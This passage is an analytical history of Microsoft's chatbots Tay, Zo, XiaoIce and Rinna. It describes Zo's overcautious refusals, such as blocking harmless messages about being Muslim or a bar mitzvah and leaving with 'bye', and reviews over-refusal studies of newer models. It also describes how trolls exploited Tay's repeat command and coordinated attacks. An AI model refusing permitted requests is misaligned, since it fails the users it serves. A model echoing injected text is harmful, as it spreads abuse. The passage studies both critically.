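Caroline Sinders, a researcher who had worked on chatbots, published her criticism of Tay the day after its launch. She argued that people always look for where a machine breaks because it is fun, just as video game players run into walls to find glitches, and that designers need to know what they find. She considered it a huge oversight to assume that users would be polite, especially on Twitter with its history of harassment. If people could teach a bot to be racist, she wrote, that was a design flaw and the designer's responsibility.

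Sinders wrongly treated Tay as being only on Twitter, and she went beyond the evidence in assuming that racist questions were training it to be more racist. Her main argument doesn't depend on either point. The canned answers about Eric Garner strengthen it, because they show that the developers expected users to bring up race and had prepared for one name.

In Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, the AI commentator Azeem Azhar said internet users had been pushing such things to the limit for nearly two decades, from the write-in votes that made "Hank the Angry Drunken Dwarf" a contender in a beauty poll to the campaign to name a British research ship Boaty McBoatface. A closer precedent was a bot Coca-Cola launched in 2015 to retweet messages from fans. Fortune (2016) recalled that Gawker Media got it to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*.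 The bot had almost the same fault as Tay's repeat command, since both let strangers put their own words on a company's account.

Microsoft also had evidence from its own chatbots. Users had been insulting XiaoIce since the summer of 2014, and "die" was among the phrases people typed most often to Rinna. Around 30% of what users typed to Mitsuku, another company's popular English-language chatbot, was abusive or sexual, according to Experience Magazine's *When Users Get Mean, These Chatbots Sass Back* (2020). At that rate, about 29,000 of Tay's 96,000 tweets would have been replies to such messages even without an organised campaign.

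Lee gave Microsoft's answer to this kind of criticism in his apology. He wrote that the company would do everything it could to limit technical exploits, but could not predict every way people might misuse a system without learning from mistakes. He added that developing AI well meant testing it with many people, often in public. Alex Champandard, who ran a Twitter bot that made pictures, offered some support in Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*. He thought people could make most reply bots produce inflammatory tweets and that the bots' owners couldn't fully control this, but he also called Microsoft naive.

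This is a reasonable defence of the answer about Ricky Gervais, which no tester would have predicted, but a poor one of the repeat command. A developer had presumably added the command, whether as a game or as a tool that was never removed, and a tester could have found the problem in a minute by typing "repeat after me" and a slur.

Testing in public also exposes people who never agreed to take part to harm. Zoe Quinn wrote that designers who don't ask how their product could hurt someone have failed, and that other people suffer for that failure.

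### Learning software and the duty to watch it

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, made a more general case against Microsoft. Their concern was learning software, meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Developers can usually trace an error in ordinary software to a piece of code and fix it, but they can't be confident how learning software will behave after release, so they should expect nasty surprises and take more care. The three had warned in 2008 that a designer's ignorance of what an artificial agent will do is itself an ethical lapse.

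They want developers to control the environment in which a program first learns, ideally with volunteers who know they are taking part in an experiment. They also call for better laws and for review boards like those that approve university research on people. Finally, they want developers to be open about what they don't know, and to test and filter more, and wait longer, before releasing a program to the public.

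However, much of Tay's worst output may have had nothing to do with learning. If the repeat command was a fixed rule, Tay failed as ordinary software does, and ordinary testing would have caught the fault. Miller and colleagues accepted the common account of what went wrong, and their argument best fits learning, the mechanism with the least evidence.

Their criticism of Microsoft's monitoring holds whatever the mechanism was. They considered human monitoring in the first 24 hours a minimum professional standard, and they asked whether Microsoft had shut Tay down because of the tweets or because of the outcry. After the instructions appeared on 4chan, Tay kept running for more than seven hours if Thomas's times are Eastern, or more than four if they are Pacific. If The Washington Post was right that staff were already editing replies, they were watching for at least some of that time and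 left the bot on.

### Checking by hand

Human approval can mean either approving what users teach a bot before the bot keeps it or approving each reply before anyone sees it.

The first kind is easy to do, because no user is waiting for the result. New material goes into a queue, and a person decides later what to add to the store. XiaoIce's developers eventually used an automatic filter for the same purpose. But requiring approval for taught material would not have stopped any of the dictated tweets, since Tay could copy a sentence without storing it.

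Azhar told Business Insider that Microsoft could have blocked certain terms and moderated Tay by hand for the first few days. Miller and colleagues went further and wrote that monitoring would have kept all of the offensive behaviour from the public. That would be true only if someone had checked each tweet before it appeared. Miller and colleagues added that the attackers, seeing no results, would probably have concluded that Tay was immune.

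| Safeguard | Dictated tweets | Offensive replies nobody dictated | Reuse of what users taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the repeat command | Stops them | No effect | Stops only what came in by dictation |
| Longer blocklist | Stops those with listed words | Stops those with listed words | Stops those with listed words |
| A person approves taught material | No effect | No effect | Stops it, if the person is careful |
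| A person approves every tweet | Stops them | Stops them | Stops it |

For one day, Microsoft could have had people check every tweet before it was posted. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds per tweet, nine people could have kept up on average. Microsoft would have needed more people at busy times, and replies would have arrived a little late, but a short delay would have suited a bot posing as a distracted teenager. Microsoft could also have made Tay tweet less.

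Having people check Tay's replies would not have worked for long, because a bot with millions of users produces far too many to check. It also would not have worked on Kik or GroupMe, where the checkers would have been reading private conversations.

### Who was speaking?

Many Twitter users had their own views on who was to blame. Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April. They found two broad reactions. Some tweets described Tay as an innocent victim whose behaviour reflected society, Twitter or millennials. Others described it as a threat and a first step towards the machines of the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy don't report how many tweets fell into each group.

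Neff and Nagy found neither view satisfying, because one put all the agency, or capacity to act, in the users and the other put it in the machine. They proposed "symbiotic agency" instead, building on proxy agency, a concept from psychology in which people get things done through others. Tay's users acted through the bot, which could do nothing without them. What it did also depended on what people imagined it was for. Some users saw it as something to break, although Microsoft had built it as a toy for young people to chat with.

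This is a good description of the situation, but it leaves open who should have behaved differently, which depends on how each tweet came about. When a troll dictated a slur, the troll supplied the words and the malice, while Microsoft supplied the account, the audience and the careless design. But a user who asked an ordinary question about Ricky Gervais contributed almost nothing to the reply, which came from Microsoft's data and program.

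The press mostly didn't make this distinction. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) observed that the media had blamed users more than the bot's designers. It also noted that companies can keep the inner workings of AI systems secret. In Tay's case, this secrecy left outsiders arguing over screenshots without access to Microsoft's logs.

### A week later

Lee had promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March, the company accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing. Tay tweeted that it was smoking cannabis in front of the police, then began posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second.

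The message was presumably meant for users who typed too quickly. But the tweets contained Tay's own username, so the program may have been replying to itself. The tweets flooded the feeds of about 200,000 followers until Microsoft took the bot offline again and made the account private. Microsoft never brought Tay back and released Zo instead in December.

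## Zo in the United States: the cost of refusing

Microsoft released Zo quietly. Twitter user Tom Hounsell found the bot on the messaging app Kik, and the blog MSPoweruser reported it on 5 December 2016. *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot* (Vanian, 2016) quoted a spokesperson confirming that the company was "experimenting with a new chatbot". Microsoft officially announced Zo eight days later.

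Unlike Tay, Zo started on Kik alone, which eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* took as a sign of caution. ITPro's *Microsoft reveals Zo chatbot as follow-up to Tay* reported that people also needed an invitation, a measure meant to prevent abuse. If so, that requirement did not last long on Kik. About a week later, MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's Zo chatbot launches on Facebook, Twitter and Snapchat* reported that anyone on Kik could talk to Zo and that only the newly added services required an invitation.

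Zo started in private chat, which limited how many people saw a bad reply. This also made trolling harder, because trolls could no longer see one another's successes on a public page.

The underlying technology had changed less. Microsoft said Zo used the technology behind XiaoIce and Rinna, and the bot still learned from its conversations with people. The company promised "strong checks and balances" to protect it from exploitation, including having staff review concerns that users raised. This is weaker than checking replies before sending them, because staff act only after someone has received a bad reply and reported it.

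### Pickles, not politics

Zo's most obvious safeguard was to refuse whole subjects. When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether Donald Trump, then president-elect, was racist, Zo replied that "that kinda language is just not a good look". Asked whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, it said politics was something "you're not supposed to casually discuss". It wouldn't talk about Brexit or Black Lives Matter either. After these four refusals, the reporter asked what it wanted to talk about, and Zo chose the question of who invented the first pickle.

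The Bloomberg article *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* also described sending Zo a short video clip of Hitler, a test Zo passed only because it couldn't read the file.

Some of these refusals are easy to defend, because a company has good reasons not to let a bot for teenagers call a politician a racist or a crook, and a user loses little by hearing about pickles instead. But Zo also refused to hear about Black Lives Matter, which is different from declining to give an opinion on it. If a teenager had been to a march and wanted to tell Zo about it as they would tell a friend, Zo would have changed the subject.

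### One word against the rest of the message

The journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin chatted with Zo from time to time for more than a year, on Kik and Facebook Messenger. Quartz published her findings in July 2018 under the title *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*.

Her best test used two messages that differed by three words. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo said it hated that this was happening and asked what had happened. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", it answered "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion". Another reply to the same message began "For the last time, pls stop talking politics". This is strong evidence that the mention of being Muslim caused the refusal.

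Zo also refused to engage when she said that a song it had sent her "played at my bar mitzvah". But it responded to "We have church on Sunday" with "sure, but I have to go to work after." This comparison is less exact, since one message is about a song and the other about a plan. "We have synagogue on Saturday" would have been a closer match. Still, Zo refused only the Jewish message, though neither was objectionable.

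Stuart-Ulin found that a trigger word set off the same series of canned refusals from Zo, wherever it appeared in a message and however much harmless text surrounded it. If Stuart-Ulin persisted, Zo left the conversation with "like im better than u bye."

A simple blocklist would behave like this, but Microsoft didn't publish the design and told Quartz that it used "semantic models" as well as rules. A trained model might have flagged "bar mitzvah" because the phrase often appears near words that Microsoft did want to block. Stuart-Ulin assumed that engineers had blocked the phrase. Microsoft declined to comment on the point.

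Microsoft's other answers were general. A spokesperson said that training Zo required "inclusivity by design" and that the company gave the bot "agency to make choices", guiding users towards topics it could handle better. Shortly after Quartz contacted the company, Zo became milder about some terms. When Stuart-Ulin mentioned Jews or Arabs, it now tried to change the subject, but it still eventually left the conversation. It responded to the messages about being Muslim and about the bar mitzvah as it had before.

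The headline's claim that Zo was "even worse" than Tay is hard to accept, because Tay had called for genocide in front of a large audience. But Zo's refusals especially affected some of the groups that Tay had insulted. A Muslim user could trigger the filter by describing an ordinary day, though a Christian user might never have noticed it.

The wording of Zo's refusals made things worse. "I'm better than you, bye" is a reasonable reply to a troll, and Zo's canned lines seem to have been written with trolls in mind. XiaoIce's teasing was also meant for trolls. But a teenager who had just confided that she was being bullied would get the same answer from Zo, which Microsoft advertised as "AI with #friendgoals". Microsoft could have kept the whole blocklist and still written a kinder fallback, such as saying sorry and asking whether she had told anyone.

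### What got through

In July 2017, a year before the Quartz article, a BuzzFeed News reporter found the opposite fault. When the reporter asked about healthcare, Zo called the Quran "very violent" in only its fourth message. Given just Osama bin Laden's name, Zo said that his capture "came after years of intelligence gathering under more than one administration."

The bin Laden reply is inaccurate, since American forces killed him, but it is hardly offensive. It matters mainly because Microsoft had programmed Zo to avoid politics. The remark about the Quran is much worse, and the filter may have missed it because it checked only what users typed. The user's question was about healthcare and probably contained no listed word. Checking Zo's replies against the same list would have stopped the remark if "Quran" was on the list at the time.

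Microsoft said that it had taken action and that such replies were rare. It also said they were wrong because they wouldn't encourage people to keep talking to Zo, which is an odd reason to object to an insult to a religion. The same objection applies to a refusal that ends with "bye".

Later that month, Business Insider got Zo to call Windows 10 Microsoft's "latest attempt at Spyware". This is another sign of how few problems developers can anticipate with a list of sensitive subjects.

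Zo's filter therefore blocked harmless messages from Muslims and Jews but let through an insult to Islam. Microsoft may have tightened the filter in the year between the BuzzFeed and Quartz reports, perhaps because of the first report. But Zo was already refusing harmless subjects at its launch, seven months before its remark about the Quran.

### Nineteen to one

Whether a blocklist is worth using depends on how many of the messages it catches are hostile. Microsoft never published that figure for Zo, so the numbers in this example are invented.

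Suppose users send 1,000 messages that contain a blocked religious word, and 50 of them are hostile. If the bot refuses all 1,000, it refuses 950 harmless messages, or 19 for each hostile one. Even that ratio overstates the blocklist's benefit, because many hostile messages would have got a harmless reply anyway. If only one in ten would have led to an offensive reply, the bot refuses 950 harmless messages to avoid 5 offensive replies.

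Now suppose that a forum organises a coordinated attack, and its members send another 4,000 hostile messages containing the same word.

| | Ordinary day | Coordinated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages refused | 50 | 4,050 |
| Harmless messages refused | 950 | 950 |
| Share of refusals that are false | 95% | 19% |

The blocklist costs ordinary users exactly as much as before, but it now does 81 times as much good. If p is the share of hostile messages, h the average harm from answering one, and c the harm from refusing a harmless message, then blocking is worthwhile when

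p × h > (1 − p) × c

On the ordinary day, refusing is therefore justified only if answering a hostile message does more than 19 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. During the attack, the threshold falls to about a quarter as much harm. It also matters whether the chat is public, because h is larger in public than in private.

Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had seen no coordinated attempts to corrupt Zo. For at least its first seven months, Zo seems to have had a filter suited to an attack that wasn't happening. Microsoft could reply that the filter kept trolls away, and that after Tay it could not risk removing it to find out. That may be true, but the refusals made Zo worse for users in order to avoid a second scandal that would have hurt mainly Microsoft.

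A company can also use its strictest filter only during an attack. Staff would have to notice the attack quickly, though, and Tay kept running for hours after trolls found its weakness.

Other developers used more selective defences. Andy Mauro, who ran the chatbot company Automat, told Quartz that its "troll models" were meant to distinguish customers with a genuine complaint from people who swore at a bot for no reason. Lauren Kunze, the head of Pandorabots, said its chatbot Mitsuku could remember details within one conversation, but a person had to approve anything users taught it before it repeated this to others. By her account, trolls organised on 4chan several times to corrupt Mitsuku and failed. Unlike Zo's filter, this approval step doesn't prevent users from discussing any subject.

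### Why lists fail on race

*Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) examined why chatbots handled race so badly and used Zo as an example. O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research.

Schlesinger and colleagues began with the blocklist, which many developers saw as the obvious lesson of Tay. Wordfilter, a free list for Twitter bots, rejects any post that contains one of its entries, even inside a longer word. Its entry for a slur against South Asians therefore also blocks posts that mention "Pakistan", which starts with the same letters. The list's creator, Darius Kazemi, said he was willing to lose a few words like that to avoid missing slurs. Schlesinger and colleagues objected that Pakistan is a whole country, and that a bot using this list makes its people invisible.

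A longer or more careful list wouldn't solve the problem, in their view, because racism isn't a property of particular words. People can be racist in polite vocabulary. They can also repeat a slur that somebody shouted at them, or reclaim it among friends. Most talk about race isn't racist, such as conversations about family history or music, or parents preparing their children for how others may treat them. Matching words against a list can't separate these cases because it ignores who is speaking and why.

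Their conversation with Zo shows a failure that a list would miss. They told Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked it to look the group up. They were impressed that Zo remembered the topic several messages later. But when they asked what it thought, making a typo in the question, it answered "Choctaw". The Choctaw come from the southeastern United States, whereas the group's members descend from the Cayuga and Ojibway peoples of what is now Ontario.

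Schlesinger and colleagues guessed that the program had connected the group's name with Indigenous peoples in general and named one of them. They called the reply racist because it treated very different nations as interchangeable. A more charitable reading is that Zo gave a nonsensical answer to a garbled question, as it often did on other subjects. They also observed more widely that Zo recognized many white electronic musicians but had trouble with black hip-hop artists. That points more clearly to a gap in its data, though they gave no counts for it either.

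They made three main proposals:

- Developers should collect conversations about race in many languages and settings, and pay properly for the work, so that a bot has better material than whatever is most common online.
- Instead of one bot that is supposed to chat about everything, several specialised bots could share a conversation. A bot that was out of its depth would say so and call in another.
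- Researchers should develop neural networks that people can adjust when they produce harmful output, and should do so with experts from outside computer science.

Schlesinger and colleagues did not build or test any of these proposals. The first was the most practical, because a bot with no good examples of a conversation about being Muslim can only improvise or refuse. The second still requires some part of the system to recognise that a message about a bar mitzvah needs no special treatment and that a conspiracy theory about Jews does, which is the judgement Zo's filter got wrong. Even so, a bot that said it could not handle the subject would have been much less hurtful than one that told the user to stop talking politics.

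### Long chats and a quiet end

Many people enjoyed talking to Zo. Microsoft said that by the official launch, more than 100,000 people in the United States had chatted with Zo, and over 5,000 of them had talked to it for more than an hour. One conversation lasted 1,229 turns over 9 hours and 53 minutes, the longest with any Microsoft chatbot at that point. A later user had a conversation with more than twice as many turns. By July 2018 the company reported over 100 million conversations, though this figure doesn't show how many people took part.

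Both these figures and the complaints can be accurate, because averages hide a problem that affects few users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a typical session lasts 20 turns, but the 2% of sessions in which a user mentions a blocked religion last only 5. The average falls from 20 to 19.7. Anyone watching conversation-turns per session (CPS) would hardly notice the change, even if Zo were driving away nearly everyone who mentioned such a religion.

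Microsoft closed Zo in stages in 2019. The bot stopped posting on Instagram, Twitter and Facebook on 1 March and stopped chatting on Twitter, Skype and Kik on 7 March. It disappeared from Facebook and from Samsung phones on the AT&T network on 19 July, and from GroupMe on 7 September.

Microsoft does not seem to have said publicly why it withdrew Zo. It did so in stages over six months, which looks planned rather than a response to an incident, and no new scandal is known to have preceded the withdrawal. The company moved XiaoIce and Rinna into a separate business the following year, so it may have been losing interest in companion chatbots.

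### False refusals in newer models

Researchers now usually call the problem over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The question is harmless but looks like one about killing a snake. Large language models can make this mistake even without a word list, because safety training can teach them to refuse requests that resemble dangerous ones.

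Several studies have found faults much like Zo's. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 freely downloadable models to answer as a person of a certain religion, race, gender or disability, then gave them simple tasks such as rating how offensive a text was. On average, the models refused 8.33% of the time as a Muslim and 5.62% as a Christian. White personas drew more refusals than Muslim ones, so minorities did not always fare worse. Refusal rates depended far more on the model than on the persona. On the offensiveness task, one version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 87% of the time, while a version of the later Llama 3.2 refused 0.1%. Google's Gemma models, by contrast, refused more in their second generation.

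*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models for both of Zo's errors, refusing harmless requests and going along with harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between their rates (r = −0.03). On one set of prompts, an Indian model called Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. A small model from Alibaba's Qwen family had rates below 1% for both, so a developer can reduce one error without accepting more of the other. Llama 3, from 2024, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, explaining that its answer might seem discriminatory.

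Many of the models in these two studies were already old when the results appeared, but single words can still trigger refusals in newer ones. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found that adding one alarming but irrelevant word to a harmless request could make a model refuse it. They tested fairly small models, and the strongest models may be less sensitive.

The strongest models disagree widely about where to draw the line in specialist fields. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 leading models 141 requests about protein design. The requests came in sets of three that posed the same kind of task but involved a harmless, a borderline or a potentially dangerous protein, much as Stuart-Ulin had kept a message the same and added "for being Muslim". Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Not all of those refusals were mistakes,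 so Weidener and colleagues also used a score called Youden's J:

J = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A perfect model scores 1, while a blocklist scores 0 on messages that contain a listed word because it refuses them all regardless of meaning. The best model, Grok 4.20, scored 0.787, although six others refused more often. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, which suggests that they came from a separate filter rather than a judgement about each request. If so, the design partly resembles Zo's, although a modern filter can consider far more than a single word.

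False refusals of ordinary requests have become less common in some leading models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But in September, Anthropic wrote that the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some harmless cybersecurity uses, because the model's greater hacking ability called for a wider safety margin. In the terms of the worked example, h had gone up, since one hostile request to a model that can break into computers may do a great deal of damage. That is a much better reason for refusing harmless requests than Microsoft had for blocking the mention of a bar mitzvah.

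## Which differences explain the outcomes

Tay differed from Microsoft's other three chatbots in so many ways that almost any theory fits its failure. In 2016, writers blamed Twitter, trolls, American manners, careless engineers and the lack of Chinese-style censorship, and each could point to a real difference.

| | XiaoIce | Rinna | Tay | Zo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the replies | Anyone on Weibo; one person or a group on WeChat and QQ | One person or a group on LINE; anyone on Twitter | Anyone on Twitter; one person or a group on Kik and GroupMe | Mostly one person or a group |
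| Users' control over replies | Reuse of conversations; no known repeat command | Replies from public web pages; no known repeat command | Repeat-after-me function; captions on users' photos | Learning from conversations; no known repeat command |
| Filtering | Some by 2016, much more by 2018 | Unknown | Some, which the repeat command bypassed | Refusal of whole subjects |
| Platform moderation | Heavy | Mostly after complaints | Mostly after complaints | Mostly after complaints |
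| Hostile users | Many, with no known organised attack | Many, with no known organised attack | Many, sharing methods on forums | Some; no coordinated attack in the first seven months |
| Legal setting | State censorship through platforms | No comparable censorship | No comparable censorship | No comparable censorship |
| Age in March 2016 | 22 months | 8 months | New | Launched about nine months later |
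| Survival | Years, despite three removals by Tencent | Years | About 16 hours | Almost three years |
| Users | 15 million on Weibo alone by early 2016 | 2.1 million LINE friends by the end of 2015 | Over 50,000 followers in a day | Over 100,000 by the official launch |
| Offensive output | Crude public replies in 2014; little record since | Praise for Hitler in a few tweets | Extensive | A few published cases |
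| Usefulness | Long conversations | Long conversations | Barely tested | Long conversations, but many false refusals |
| Freedom from censorship | Low | High | High | High |

The filtering row is the least certain, because Microsoft didn't publish what any of these bots filtered in 2016. The outcomes may also have separate causes. A fondness for chatbots could explain why millions of people talked to XiaoIce but be unrelated to why Tay praised Hitler.

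### One bot on several platforms

The cleanest comparison is between Tay's public and private conversations. According to Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016), Microsoft offered the bot on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe, and MIT Technology Review noted that its Twitter followers could also send it direct messages. The same program, with the same persona, was therefore talking to people in public and in private on the same day. If the public setting caused the trouble, Tay should have behaved better on Kik.

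Nobody seems to have published enough of Tay's private replies to check whether it behaved better in private. Screenshots from Kik would be scarce if Tay behaved well there, but also if it behaved badly and nobody looked. Microsoft could have counted the offensive replies per thousand on each service. But any difference could have come from the users as well as the exposure, since the trolls presumably went where other people could see the results.

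XiaoIce allows a similar comparison with better records, and the result suggests that public exposure did not decide everything. In Nautilus, Microsoft's Yongdong Wang wrote that XiaoIce had become the sixth most active celebrity on Weibo, the public platform, and that a single post there had generated over 663,000 conversations. That is about seven times the number of tweets Tay sent in its first day. Yet Weibo is not known to have removed XiaoIce in these years, while Tencent removed it three times from WeChat or QQ, where people talked to it in private chats and groups.

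This comparison holds the country, the language and the national censorship system constant. The platforms still have different owners, and Tencent had commercial reasons to dislike a Microsoft product. The removals also happened in different years, to different versions of the bot. A chatbot's survival evidently depends on its host as well as on what it says, but the comparison can't show how much exposure matters.

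### Rinna and Tay in the same week

SoraNews24's *As Microsoft US's AI chatbot turns racist troll, Japan's won't shut up* (2016) blamed Twitter for Tay's collapse and called releasing a chatbot there "insanity". But its examples of Rinna's good manners were also tweets. Both bots were answering strangers publicly on Twitter that week, so the platform alone can't explain why only Tay became a scandal.

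The article's other explanation was national "Internet cultures". Microsoft ran both Rinna and Tay on Twitter, but culture was only one of several remaining differences between the two cases. Rinna had been on Twitter for about three months, while Tay had just arrived. Tay also had a repeat command, and nobody has documented one for Rinna. Tay's attackers were posting instructions for one another.

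The outcomes were also less different than the article suggested, since Rinna told people that it loved Hitler. A few curious users got it to say this without any special trick. But Rinna posted few offensive tweets, while Tay posted so many that Microsoft was still deleting them the next day. An explanation therefore has to account for how much offensive output each chatbot produced, more than for why it produced any.

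### Tay and Zo in the same country

Zo talked to Americans for almost three years without a comparable scandal, so American culture alone can't explain Tay's failure. Neither can the company, the language or the teenage persona, which the two chatbots shared.

It is hard to tell how much the filter, the most obvious explanation, contributed to the different outcomes of Tay and Zo, because Microsoft changed nearly everything else at the same time. Wired UK's *Microsoft chatbot Zo is a censored version of Tay* (2016) emphasized the filter in its headline. Microsoft also started Zo on a private messaging app, limited access by invitation and avoided publicity. Zo had no known repeat command, and trolls may have been less interested in breaking a second Microsoft chatbot than the first.

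Microsoft reported no coordinated attack on Zo in its first seven months, so the filter may never have faced an attack like the one Tay failed to withstand. The filter did miss an insult to the Quran in an ordinary conversation. Zo is good evidence that a social chatbot could survive in the United States, but it does little to show which precaution made that possible.

### Second chances

Both bots failed within a week of their first launch. XiaoIce's first launch lasted three days before Tencent ended it, complaining about junk accounts and lewd language. Comparing Tay's first day with XiaoIce's second year therefore makes XiaoIce look more successful than a comparison of their debuts would.

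Microsoft brought XiaoIce back after about a month but never relaunched Tay. It also left Rinna on Twitter after the bot's remarks about Hitler. The bots' survival therefore depended partly on which ones Microsoft chose to give another chance. XiaoIce's offences were far milder than Tay's, though, and a company can recover more easily from complaints about spam than from tweets calling for genocide.

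A second chance also gives developers time to find faults. XiaoIce's average conversation grew from 5 turns to 19 in its first 15 months, so its developers were clearly making it more engaging. Its 22 months of practice plausibly made it safer too, but nobody outside the company can show this because Microsoft published no comparable figures for offensive replies.

### Attitudes to chatbots in East Asia and the United States

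Research supports the claim that people in China, and to a lesser extent Japan, are more open to a chatbot as company than people in the United States. This is narrower than the common cultural explanation that Chinese and Japanese users are simply nicer.

Psychologists at a Canadian university surveyed attitudes toward chatbots in two studies. In the larger one, 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States rated how much they would enjoy a conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. Chinese participants expected to enjoy the chatbot more than the stranger, while Americans expected to enjoy the stranger much more. The researchers then showed participants a short exchange and told them that one person in it had come to feel emotionally close to their conversation partner, described as either a chatbot or another person. Americans approved less of the closeness when the partner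 was a chatbot, but Chinese participants' approval did not differ significantly between the two.

The Japanese participants fell between the Chinese and the Americans. Relative to talking to a person, they expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than Americans did. But learning that the conversation partner was a chatbot lowered their approval of the bond about as much as it lowered the Americans', so "East Asian" is too broad a label for the finding. Both the Chinese and the Japanese participants were more inclined than Americans to attribute human qualities to technology, and this statistically accounted for part of the difference in expected enjoyment.

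The other survey also supports a cultural explanation. Among students of East Asian descent in Canada, those from abroad expected to enjoy a chatbot slightly more than those born in Canada.

But none of the participants talked to a chatbot. They read an exchange, and the researchers dropped about 34% of the Chinese recruits, 29% of the Japanese and 10% of the Americans for misidentifying who was talking in it. The significant differences between countries remained when the researchers included these people. The harder problem is that the larger survey took place years after XiaoIce had made social chatbots familiar in China, so the bot's popularity may have helped create the attitude that supposedly explains it. The researchers asked only one question about exposure to technology.

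For *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 753,807 tweets from the United States and 199,089 Weibo posts about chatbots and voice assistants, from July 2017 to January 2023, and used a program to sort them by topic. Requests for practical tasks, such as setting an alarm, made up 44.2% of the sorted American tweets and 10.9% of the Chinese posts. Sociable exchanges, such as joking or flirting with the assistant, made up 3.7% in the United States and 16.8% in China. Chinese users had sociable exchanges even with Siri, which Apple designed for tasks.

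Liu and colleagues also measured tone. Like Rinna's developers, they turned words into vectors and compared their directions. For a group of chatbot names, the score was

score = (average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words) / standard deviation

on a scale from −2 to 2. Chatbots scored 0.265 in China and 0.024 in the United States, so Chinese posts associated them with somewhat more positive language. For companion chatbots the gap was wider, at 0.792 against 0.153. But XiaoIce was the only companion in the Chinese data and Replika the only one in the American data, so that gap may reflect the two products rather than the two countries.

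Their scores for warmth and competence are harder to trust. American posts scored 1.229 for competence overall, but every type of chatbot in the American data scored below zero when Liu and colleagues analysed it separately. The topic percentages also leave out more than half of the posts from each country because the program couldn't assign them to a topic.

Culture is difficult to isolate from politics. Political topics made up 2.2% of the sorted American tweets and none of the Chinese posts. Many of those political tweets were jokes about Siri and Donald Trump. Chinese users may be less interested in asking Siri political questions, or they may have learned not to post the answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that censorship, platform moderation and self-censorship could all have affected their data, so a study of Weibo can't simply be taken as evidence of what Chinese people like.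 Even so, research using two different methods found more interest in sociable chatbots in China, and that interest probably helped XiaoIce become popular.

### Hostile users and organised ones

People who enjoy a chatbot's company may also enjoy tormenting it. Chinese and Japanese users did torment their chatbots, although Language Log's *AI for youth* (2016), published shortly after Tay's failure, raised the question of why they "never thought much of messing around with it." That same month, Wu and colleagues published their list of Rinna's most common messages, with "die" near the top. Chinese users had started insulting XiaoIce within two months of its launch, and they later got it to make a joke about the "China dream" that offended patriots.

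Having mostly polite users would not have protected XiaoIce, because a few people can do a lot of damage. If only one in 10,000 of the 15 million people who chatted with it on Weibo had wanted to make it say something vile, that would still have been 1,500 people. Tay may not have had more attackers than that, but they had a forum where they could compare notes and a trick that any of them could use.

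Japan and China had such forums too. The founder of 4chan modelled it on a Japanese image board. In 2001, users of another Japanese forum, 2channel, flooded *Time* magazine's online poll for person of the year with votes for a disgraced comedian. In January 2016, two months before Tay, members of a Chinese forum called Di Ba organised a flood of comments on the Facebook page of Tsai Ing-wen, who had just won Taiwan's presidential election. People in both countries were therefore able to mount a coordinated attack, but there is no sign that they mounted one against Rinna or XiaoIce.

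Differences in users' motives are a more likely explanation than differences in their manners. Microsoft launched Tay on a public account, with heavy publicity and a promise that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. For users of 4chan's /pol/ board, making a large American company's teenage character praise Hitler was both a joke and propaganda. Chinese nationalists had no obvious reason to do the same to XiaoIce.

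Culture may still have had an indirect effect by influencing which remarks people find shocking and therefore try to get a chatbot to say. Few people seem to have asked Rinna about Hitler until users had made a game of it with Tay. But ideas of a good prank can differ between countries without one population being kinder than another.

Organised attacks don't always succeed, either. Mind Matters (2018) described 4chan's failed attempts to corrupt the chatbot Mitsuku. Its makers said it resisted them because humans had to approve whatever it learned. That safeguard would not have stopped the tweets that users dictated to Tay, but if the makers were right, a different design stopped similar attackers working in the same language.

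MIT Technology Review proposed another design change, arguing that Tay would have been more agreeable if it could detect when people were messing with it. XiaoIce's stock joke about screenshots had a similar effect, whether or not the program recognized the provocation. The attack on Tay worked because the bot had a simple weakness, which became a scandal within hours because so many people exploited it. Rinna's remarks about Hitler suggest what happens when only a few people try to exploit a weakness.

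### Moderation on Weibo, LINE and Twitter

Between 2014 and 2016, troublemakers took a bigger personal risk on Weibo than on Twitter. Beijing's city government had required Weibo users to register under their real names since 2012, although they could still post under a nickname. Sina, which ran Weibo, admitted that it had not fully enforced this, and national rules imposed the same requirement in 2015. From September 2013, courts could also imprison the author of a defamatory post if 500 people had shared it or 5,000 had viewed it. Weibo checked posts against keyword lists and employed people to delete what the software missed.

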